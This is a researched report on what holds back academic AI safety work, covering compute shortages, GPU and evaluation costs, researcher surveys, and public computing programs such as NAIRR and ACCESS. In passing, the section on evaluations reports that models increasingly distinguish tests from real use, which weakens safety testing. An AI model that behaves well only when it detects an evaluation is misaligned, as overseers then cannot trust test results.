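# What Impedes Academic Researchers from Doing AI Safety Work

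## What is academic AI safety research, and how can we tell what holds it back?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause harm or behave in ways their makers did not intend, and of how to measure and prevent this. University groups do part of it, alongside AI companies, nonprofit institutes and government bodies. The field has no settled boundary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition dropped to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. Many of the academics who study bias and privacy call their subject AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped 6,442 papers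 from twelve conferences and found that safety and ethics have largely separate literatures, with few papers bridging them.

Much of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Companies usually keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to themselves. Outsiders use these models through an API, which lets a program send requests and receive replies. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Running or training a model takes computing power, or compute, mostly from GPUs, which are chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU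 working for one hour.

### What each kind of project needs

Theoretical work, such as a proof about when a rational agent would let someone switch it off, requires a salary, mathematical training and time, but almost no compute. It makes up a small share of conference papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, language-processing and ethics conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 that met a narrow definition of safety, 37 dealt with the theory of agents and alignment.

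The largest group was interpretability, with 761 papers. Interpretability studies which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. This work requires access to the model's weights, so university researchers usually need an open-weight model and GPUs with enough memory to hold it.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how often it misbehaves. Red-teaming, which accounted for 422 of Silva's papers, tests a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. An API account and a budget for requests can be enough for both. Researchers tend to run into other problems. An attack may breach the company's terms of use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it was.

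Other experiments train models, for example to instil a value or remove dangerous knowledge. They need model weights, GPUs and somebody who can keep a training run going. Silva counted 398 papers on alignment training. The scale varies enormously, but most published work in neighbouring fields is small-scale. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that stated a number of GPUs, about 88% used eight or fewer.

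Studies with human subjects, such as an experiment on whether a flattering chatbot changes people's decisions, need participants, money to pay them and training in social-science methods. They also need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that reviews such research. About 1% of Silva's safety papers study people. Policy research needs documents, interviews and legal or economic expertise, and sometimes information that only a company or regulator has. Silva found 21 papers on policy and governance, though policy scholars often publish in journals and reports that a count of papers at these conferences does not include.

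Obstacles have already affected these numbers, so we can't infer needs directly from them. Silva found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, which could be because academics lack the models for such work, prefer other topics or publish it elsewhere. The scarcity of human studies also has more than one possible explanation. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and ethics researchers were short of time, money and participants, and that technical researchers valued such studies less.

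### One project from idea to promotion

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that chatbots give in when a user insists on a false medical belief. She wants to measure how often frontier models do this, find the cause inside a model, train a version that doesn't give in, and test whether people make better choices with it.

Her adviser may doubt that the topic will produce papers a hiring committee respects, and the project can end there. If it continues, she needs a grant to cover her stipend, API fees and payments to participants. A rejection can end the project, and a slow decision can arrive after the models she proposed to test have been replaced. She also needs colleagues. A survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, had a median of four contributors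 and took a median of 123 days. One of the four may have to be an engineer, since *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) points out that large computing clusters require dedicated staff, whom academic groups often lack.

Limited compute and model access are more likely to change her project than to stop it. With few GPUs, she trains a smaller model and makes a weaker claim about large ones. If a company withholds its model's weights, she looks for the cause in an open-weight model and hopes the finding also applies to the company's model. Academics have adapted in this way before. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a shift towards models that companies had already trained and released, such as BERT, Google's 2018 language model. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the number of papers using or studying BERT and its relatives rose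 from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, which would look like growth to someone who only counted papers.

When she runs tests through the API, the company may suspend her account if her prompts look like misuse, and she may fear a lawsuit. She can't start the experiment with people until the IRB approves it. Reviewers then have to accept the paper, perhaps after newer models have replaced the ones in it, and a hiring or promotion committee has to give her credit for it. At any point, an AI company may offer her a much larger salary.

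### How much of the research universities do

The widest count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. It estimates that about 45,000 safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. ETO counts research meant to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes work on robustness, explainability and bias but excludes most public-policy research. Silva uses a far narrower definition, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. By that definition, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. ETO's 2% and Silva's 6.4% describe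 different bodies of work, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for a direct comparison of universities with companies. It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Its "safety and reliability" category includes technical and policy research, before and after a model's release. The universities had 795 papers in this category and the companies had 383.

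That two-to-one lead understates academia's output, since six universities are a small part of academia. It also understates the companies' work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reasons why a company may not publish its safety research, including the risk of helping competitors and the effort of writing a paper. Although the universities published more, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The balance also varies by subject. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers on misinformation and related abuses, compared with 8 from the companies.

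Neither count covers nonprofits, but a rough headcount does. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. University groups hold about 131 of the roughly 620 active positions in its technical table, or about a fifth. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90, and nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes have the rest. The figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and one reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, not the 30 in the table. The method also works better for organisations with a safety team than for universities, where a professor may write one safety paper a year and five on other topics. A fifth is therefore probably too low for academia's share of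 everyone who does some safety research, and closer to its share of those who do only safety research.

### When an obstacle binds

An obstacle is binding if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would lead to more or better research. In development economics, *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) similarly advised governments to look for the constraint whose easing would increase growth most, which need not be the largest distortion in the economy. Abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing, for example, will achieve little if firms see nothing worth investing in. In the same way, giving more GPUs to a department that has very few will achieve little if nobody there has a question that requires them.

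Hausmann and colleagues split the effect of easing a constraint into two parts. The direct effect, λ, is the improvement if no other distortion reacted. The indirect effect comes through all the other distortions and can be negative, so a reform that looks sensible alone can leave a country worse off. Because indirect effects are so hard to predict, they recommend targeting the constraints with the largest λ.

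In research, indirect effects matter most when two resources are of little use without each other. For example, a group that has a GPU cluster but no engineer to run it, or an engineer but no GPUs, gains little. Neither shortage binds by itself, but relieving both would help. The failure of a single remedy is therefore weak evidence that the obstacle wasn't real. The test also covers the quality of research as well as the quantity, so an obstacle can bind even if the number of papers stays the same, as when the student with the medical chatbots settles for a model too small to answer her question.

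### Ranking the evidence

Complaints and open letters are the weakest evidence that an obstacle holds back research. They can show, for example, that researchers' accounts get suspended and that many people object. But the signatories have usually already chosen a remedy, and readers can't learn from the letter what research they would have done with it.

Surveys of stated obstacles rank higher because researchers can put the same questions to people with no grievance, but the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly among attendees of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI and required a minimum of research engagement, such as one published paper or a senior post. About 88% of respondents were substantially or fully engaged in research. Their answers are good evidence of what hampers people inside the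 field, but the survey was unlikely to reach people who considered entering it and decided against it, such as a psychologist who saw what the work would take and went back to studying memory.

Economists ran into this problem when they surveyed firms about innovation. The firms that innovated most kept reporting the most obstacles, which made obstacles appear to help innovation. *What hampers innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2011) separated "revealed" barriers, which a firm discovers by trying to innovate, from "deterring" barriers, which keep it from trying at all. Firms with no wish to innovate also distort the results, because they have few obstacles to report and so make obstacles look harmless when they are compared with active firms. *Is money all?* (Pellegrino and Savona, 2013) excluded such firms from four waves of a British survey covering 2002 to 2010 and followed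 the rest over time. It found that demand and market conditions mattered as much as finance in explaining why firms failed to innovate, whereas most earlier studies had looked at finance alone. A survey of academics would likewise have to reach people outside AI safety and separate those who wanted to enter the field from those who never did.

Records of abandoned projects are even better evidence, because they tie an obstacle to specific research that did not happen. A rejected application or correspondence with an IRB can establish the plan, the date and the stated reason. But little was lost if the researcher moved on to something equally good, and researchers who gave up before writing anything down leave no record.

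The strongest evidence comes from comparing researchers who have a resource with otherwise similar researchers who lack it, but the two groups often differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank, and that GPU capability explained almost none of the variation between papers. This is a reason to doubt that more hardware makes the typical paper much more influential. But groups with more GPUs tend to differ in other ways too. The data are also incomplete, since only 5,360 of the 13,921 papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and they exclude projects that were too weak or too expensive to reach publication.

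A natural experiment avoids much of this, because an outside event gives some researchers the resource and not others. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studies one in genetics. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont, whose patents covered two ways of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a one-page form and a small fee replaced costly licences and yearly reports to the company. Mice made by a third method, knock-out, became no easier to obtain, so they served as the comparison. The study tracked citations to the papers that had introduced 2,171 engineered mice. After the agreements, research on the Cre-lox and Onco mice expanded into new subjects. Most of the additional citations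 came from authors who were new to those mice, many of them at new institutions, so a survey of the licensed laboratories in 1997 would have missed these authors.

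## How far does a shortage of computing power hold safety research back?

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers what had limited their work, and more named people and data than compute. Plans to strengthen academic AI research often start with computing power instead. American proposals for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers compute, data and models, called for $2.25 billion, largely on the belief that universities fall behind because they have too few GPUs.

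### The Georgetown survey

For a survey, Gelles and colleagues from a policy research centre at Georgetown University listed 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. They used LinkedIn to add 3,894 people in AI jobs at companies. They sent most of the invitations in June 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the complete responses, 274 came from academics.

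Respondents rated how important various factors had been to their most significant project of the past five years. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important for 90%, large amounts of compute for 52%, and unique data for 51%. This comparison favours talent a little, because few people would say that skill was unimportant to their best work, and the question about compute specified *large* amounts. Asked to choose what they would do first if their current project's budget doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

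The answers about changed plans come closest to testing whether a lack of compute limits research, and they indicate that it changed more projects than it ended. In 2022, 76% of respondents said they had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute, while 43% said they had never rejected one for that reason. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

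Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics spent less on compute, but the two groups reported about the same number of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. Academics more often said that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. In its summary of the results, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

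The survey's age is a serious weakness. Gelles and colleagues collected the answers months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They acknowledged that foundation models need a great deal of compute, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority has grown. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight major conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. The preference for hiring may also have changed, since AI tools now write some of the code that respondents wanted programmers to write. The head of Nvidia's applied research teams, which rely heavily on AI, told Fortune (2026) that the teams' main complaint was too few GPUs.

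The survey also covered AI research in general, including computer vision and robotics, and its published results don't separate safety researchers from the rest. Of the roughly 31,000 people on its list, 533 answered, a response rate below 2%. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because people with poor hardware had a reason to answer a survey about compute, but those who had already left research because of poor hardware were less likely to receive the email.

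The 43% who never rejected a project over compute may include researchers who avoid projects that would need more than they have. One respondent would have loved more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about it, and academics at the top of the range worried most of all. Surveys of innovating firms found the same pattern. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who choose compute-intensive work run into the limits, while others pick topics where the limits don't matter.

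### The hardware academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of the hardware available to 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. About 60% of them were doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster three out of five or lower, meaning that some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive.

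Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people unhappy with their hardware may be over-represented. But the figure of four GPUs has independent support from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which also found a median of four in accepted papers. That median is probably somewhat low, because when researchers were asked directly, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their papers stated and 15% said they had used fewer.

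The type of GPU matters as much as the number. Khandelwal and colleagues list the RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost $1,300 in 2024, at 70 trillion operations per second, and the A100, a $19,000 data-centre chip, at 310 trillion. At those speeds, the A100 does more than four times as many calculations in an hour. Academics in the Georgetown survey could therefore have reported as many GPU-hours as industry researchers but done far fewer calculations, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge.

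Waiting and maintenance add to the shortage. Some of Khandelwal's respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. AI researchers and computing specialists described the same problem at an American workshop that discussed plans for NAIRR. Their report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), explains that many groups prefer to run their own machines because they can count on them before a deadline. Graduate students then repair failed machines and update software when they could be doing research. The report also describes academics as resigned to whatever work their hardware allows. The participants had an interest in public investment, but they also reported that most academic projects need small or medium amounts of compute, which weakens the case for very large machines.

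Computing resources vary enormously between institutions. One of Khandelwal's respondents expected that Swiss universities would share 10,000 H100s, the data-centre chip that followed the A100. Another, at an American liberal arts college, had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

Universities are also falling further behind companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates continued for five years, university capacity would slightly more than double and industrial capacity would grow eighteenfold. The estimate covers large installations at leading research universities, so it may not apply to smaller colleges or professors' own computers. The gap affects who builds models. According to *Who Gets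 to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

The gap in computing power between universities and companies matters more for some research questions than for others. A student who needs four GPUs to study an open-weight model is no worse off when Meta buys another hundred thousand. But the gap hurts research on how the most capable models acquire their behaviour, because the models universities can train are becoming less like the ones companies deploy.

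### Compute and citations

Academic papers that use more GPUs are cited only slightly more, which suggests that lack of compute isn't spoiling a large share of academic research. Chen and colleagues ranked language-processing papers from 2020 to 2023 by the capability of the GPUs they reported. Each year, the top fifth had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others.

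Author reputation may explain part of even this small advantage. In a subset of papers with fuller records, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.1 percentile points in citation rank. That fell to 2.7 points after Chen and colleagues accounted for the authors' and institutions' earlier records. On a second citation measure, which compares papers across a wider field, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

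Several respondents to the Georgetown survey mentioned the gap with industry, and one complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments" for which the authors lacked compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* partly tests this complaint by comparing accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections. The rejected and withdrawn papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Only about one paper in six reported its number of GPUs, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

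These studies are good evidence that more hardware would not greatly improve most published academic work. They are much weaker evidence about safety research that needs a large training run, because researchers who can't afford the run can't publish its results. GPU counts also leave out research done through an API, which runs on the company's hardware. Chen and colleagues expect budgets and access to models to account for more of the divide over time.

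### What typical projects cost

A standard rule gives the approximate number of operations needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

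Training a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, on 500 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, so the run takes 5.25 × 10⁷ seconds on one chip, or about 14,600 GPU-hours. Four H100s would take 152 days.

Measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that this is realistic. They timed a few steps of training on various GPUs and worked out how long the whole run would last. Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on about 300 billion tokens, would take 69 days on four H100s or 170 days on four A100s. With 500 billion tokens, it would take about 115 or 283 days. They had first searched for the fastest software settings, which for a smaller Pythia model on four A100s cut the time from 41 days to 18. A skilled engineer can save a group as much time as a second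 set of GPUs, which may be one reason why the Georgetown respondents ranked people first.

Renting avoids the wait but costs money that most academics in Khandelwal's survey did not have. In *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, Narahari, who writes for a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour and cites a market median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for prepaid capacity on Amazon's cloud. The 7-billion-parameter run costs about $49,000 at the median price and about $87,000 at Amazon's.

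These prices have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for H100s in spring 2026, as demand from AI companies grew. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median hourly price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed in that time. The median for the generation that includes the H100 and A100 rose much less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

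Other kinds of safety research are far cheaper. The table uses the same 7-billion-parameter model and $3.39 price for projects that need GPUs. Its estimates for tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Project | GPU-hours | Time on four H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of an existing model, 5 million tokens | under 1 | minutes | under $2 |
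| 100 fine-tuning runs, 305 million tokens each | about 890 | 9 days | about $3,000 |
| Training one model from scratch | about 14,600 | 152 days | about $49,000 |
| Training two models, one as a control | about 29,200 | 304 days | about $99,000 |
| One agent on PaperBench, once | mostly API fees | – | about $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once | mostly API fees | – | about $40,000 |
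| The same nine models, eight times | mostly API fees | – | about $320,000 |

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something in a model's internal signals, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. The researcher only has to run the model, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training the classifier adds little computation. Even if the GPU works at a tenth of the speed assumed above, 10,000 texts of 500 tokens take about half an hour. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough.

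Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The figure of 305 million tokens comes from an experiment on removing a safeguard from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the price of that run below $100, and the formula gives about $30. A study needs many runs because researchers compare methods and repeat each one with different random starting points, but a hundred runs fit into nine days on typical academic hardware.

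The cost of evaluating an agent depends heavily on the model and the task. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which takes hours per paper. A full run of GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score, so a careful group can avoid some of the expense.

Safety tests have to be repeated because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Hugging Face gives the example of an agent that succeeded in 60% of customer-service tasks on a single run, but in only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Detecting rare misbehaviour takes even more runs. If an agent does something dangerous with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs,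 a researcher needs 299 runs. The nine-benchmark exercise in the table cost $1.84 per run, so 299 runs would cost about $550 for one model in one situation, or $55,000 for a hundred situations.

Conventional chatbot tests are much cheaper. Suppose the doctoral student with the medical chatbots sends 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each and gets answers of the same length. At the rates Hugging Face quotes, she pays $450 to test Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model from 2025, and $2.50 to test Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and much cheaper one. Researchers can also shrink such tests, often ranking models correctly with a hundredth of the original computation. For tests of agents, the best general method cuts costs only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

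### The research that compute stops

A shortage of compute most clearly holds back experiments that change how a model is first trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developers remove the relevant texts before training. No existing model was suitable for this test, so they trained several with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the texts and some without. Filtering the texts alone took 80 H100s a day and a half. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards.

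The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Even they had to end training early to leave compute for the filtering experiments. A university group with four H100s would need ten months to train one filtered model and one control of roughly this size, whereas the median foundation-model project takes about four months from start to finish. Most academic groups have slower chips and share them. Still, 17% of Khandelwal's respondents trained models from scratch, all with under a billion parameters.

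A smaller version of an experiment can give a different result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* applied the same idea to protein models, removing viral proteins from the training data. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities more in larger models, and those abilities took more resources to restore. A researcher who could afford only the smallest model would have underestimated how well the safeguard works.

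But one group's expensive run can remove the obstacle for many others. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so a student can now attack the safeguard or study its effects for the price of a fine-tuning run. The released models don't help a researcher who wants to filter different texts or change the training method.

Independent testing of advanced agents is the other area where money often limits what academics can do. A group can usually afford to test one agent on one benchmark. Hugging Face estimates that a publishable comparison of six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000. The people behind the estimate run a project for sharing test results, which they propose as the remedy. Their examples measure ability more than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests with long tasks and many repetitions.

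Cheaper tests may also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that modest limits on an agent's compute led testers to underestimate its ability at cyberattack tasks. It has since tested frontier models with large budgets on software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that fixed budgets can hide a model's abilities. An academic who finds that an agent can't complete a dangerous task may therefore have shown only that it can't do so within the test's budget.

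Interpretability researchers usually run out of GPU memory before they run out of GPU-hours. Four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold about 160 billion parameters at the usual precision, but that leaves no memory for the calculations, and several of the strongest open-weight models are larger. Researchers can store the parameters less precisely, which alters the model slightly, or spread the model over several machines, which 41% of Khandelwal's respondents could not do on their institution's cluster. Otherwise they have to study a smaller model, which supports only weaker conclusions about the largest ones.

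Most other safety research can be done on the hardware universities have. Probes, modest fine-tuning studies and tests of chatbots fit within an ordinary group's budget, and theory, policy research and human studies need even less. Only 13% of the papers examined in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* focused on pretraining, the only kind of work that used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The shortage itself reduces that share. Most respondents to Khandelwal's survey wanted to run more expensive experiments, but researchers at Nvidia also want to.

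## Do public and charitable computing programs reach safety researchers?

American academics who have too few GPUs can apply for free computing time. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports most academic computer science, runs ACCESS, which allocates supercomputer time for any kind of research. NAIRR accepts only AI projects and also offers cloud computing and models from private companies. Safety researchers use both programs, as do researchers who model proteins and wildfires.

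### How an allocation works

Small requests to ACCESS are quick. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026), a talk by the former head of ACCESS allocations, describes four sizes of project. The smallest requires an abstract and the next a one-page description. For these two, computing centres check only that the project suits their machines. The two larger sizes require three pages and ten pages, and a panel reviews the requests. Successful applicants receive credits, which they exchange for time on a particular machine. In 2024, a typical project took nine days from request to first use, and ACCESS approved 91% of projects. Graduate students can lead projects, so the doctoral student with the medical chatbots could apply herself.

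The approval rate is probably high in large part because many people request little, but even one chip is valuable. *AquiLLM* (2026) tested an AI research assistant for astronomers on a single H100 through ACCESS. At the prices the paper lists for September 2026, renting that chip around the clock would cost about $1,500 to $2,600 a month from a specialist company, or $5,100 to $8,000 from Amazon or Microsoft.

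NAIRR is slower. Applicants usually work at an American college, university or nonprofit, though a company with a federal research grant can also apply. They write a three-page proposal and, according to Deems, wait six to eight weeks. The median foundation-model project takes about four months, so the wait adds at least a third to its schedule. A newer start-up option provides a small, fixed amount within two weeks.

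The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, in 2024, prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" over every other subject. Its listed aims included testing, interpretability and resistance to attack. Reviewers also considered whether the team needed the machines, how ready it was to start and how much experience it had with large computers. Projects were supposed to finish within six months.

NAIRR provides staff help along with hardware. Applicants state whether support from the computing centre would be essential, helpful or unnecessary. *Hubble* (2025), a study of how language models memorise their training texts, thanks five people at the San Diego Supercomputer Center and Nvidia for system support, and three more at Nvidia for advice on training software. A group without an engineer may need this help as much as the GPUs. NAIRR has also arranged closer collaborations with companies.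 Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* describes eight, due to end by June 2026, including work on merging language models that write code.

### NAIRR after the pilot

The pilot began in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that it connected more than 400 research teams and educators with computing and other resources in its first 18 months. That number reached about 900 in the first two and a half years. But many applicants received nothing, at least at first. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, an approval rate below 60%, though some of the other requests may still have been under review.

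The pilot was supposed to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a lasting part of its research infrastructure, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports. In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego center's announcement, puts the award at $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. Press reports of $35 million a year were wrong; NSF's call for proposals capped the award at $35 million for the whole period.

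The operations center will use this money to run a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. NSF excluded buying or operating hardware for researchers from the award, as well as competitions to select and fund new resources, so computing time still has to come from federal agencies and from companies that contribute voluntarily. By contrast, the federal task force that planned NAIRR asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for the resources themselves.

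NAIRR's future is also less certain than the word "permanent" implies. NSF will review the operations center after 24 months, and continued funding depends on performance, priorities and available money. The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would write NAIRR into federal law, but NSF could set up the operations center without the act.

A second NSF program also pays for staff and training but not for computing. In August 2026, the agency announced $100 million for regional AI infrastructure hubs. It expects to make about ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years (*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, 2026). The universities, states, companies and charities in each hub must pay for all the computing, while NSF will fund system administrators, training,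 and specialists who help researchers use the hardware. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so the hubs can't yet have relieved any shortage.

Paying for staff makes sense if expertise is scarcer than compute, as Gelles and colleagues' respondents suggested. But a region that can't raise the money for GPUs won't get NSF-funded staff either. The hubs are meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the program's stated goals don't include safety, though a safety researcher at a member university may well get time on the machines.

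The faster route, ACCESS, may change because NSF's current award for it ends in 2027, as Allen and Taufer note. Most ACCESS machines are also available through NAIRR, so the end of ACCESS would not by itself take the hardware away. But researchers would lose the one-paragraph application and nine-day turnaround, which matter most to a student who wants to try an idea before asking for more computing time. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) finds that the number of users and the cost of hardware are growing faster than public investment. It recommends that NSF concentrate on what researchers need and can't get from their own institutions.

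### State, foreign and charitable programs

New York has gone further than most states. Its universities share Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo. According to the University at Buffalo CCR's *Empire AI Cluster Information*, campus staff create an account and a project for a professor there, Empire AI's staff review and activate it, and the professor can then request accounts for students. The process is simple, but it is open only to people at member universities. California is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute and gave it until January 1, 2027, to report.

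Britain's AI Research Resource has far more hardware than most universities could buy. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In under six hours it can provide the GPU-hours needed for the experiment costed earlier, which trains one 7-billion-parameter model and a control. Getting a share is difficult for a safety researcher. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and one of the three application routes open at the start of 2026 was only for small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products. The European Union's AI factories, which combine supercomputers with support staff, also give priority to start-ups and small companies, though scientists can apply through separate calls.

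The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a cluster solely for safety research. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation lists 80 A100 GPUs, down more than two-thirds from the 256 listed on an earlier page. At that time, the center accepted new outside applications only from researchers with a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, so students whose advisers had no such grant could not apply.

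The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* sets no cap on GPUs or GPU-hours for approved projects, but its scheduling rules favour smaller experiments. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run, jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority, and reserving GPUs before a conference deadline may be impossible. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods, after which researchers can apply for an extension. The center also excludes research that makes models safer only by making them more capable.

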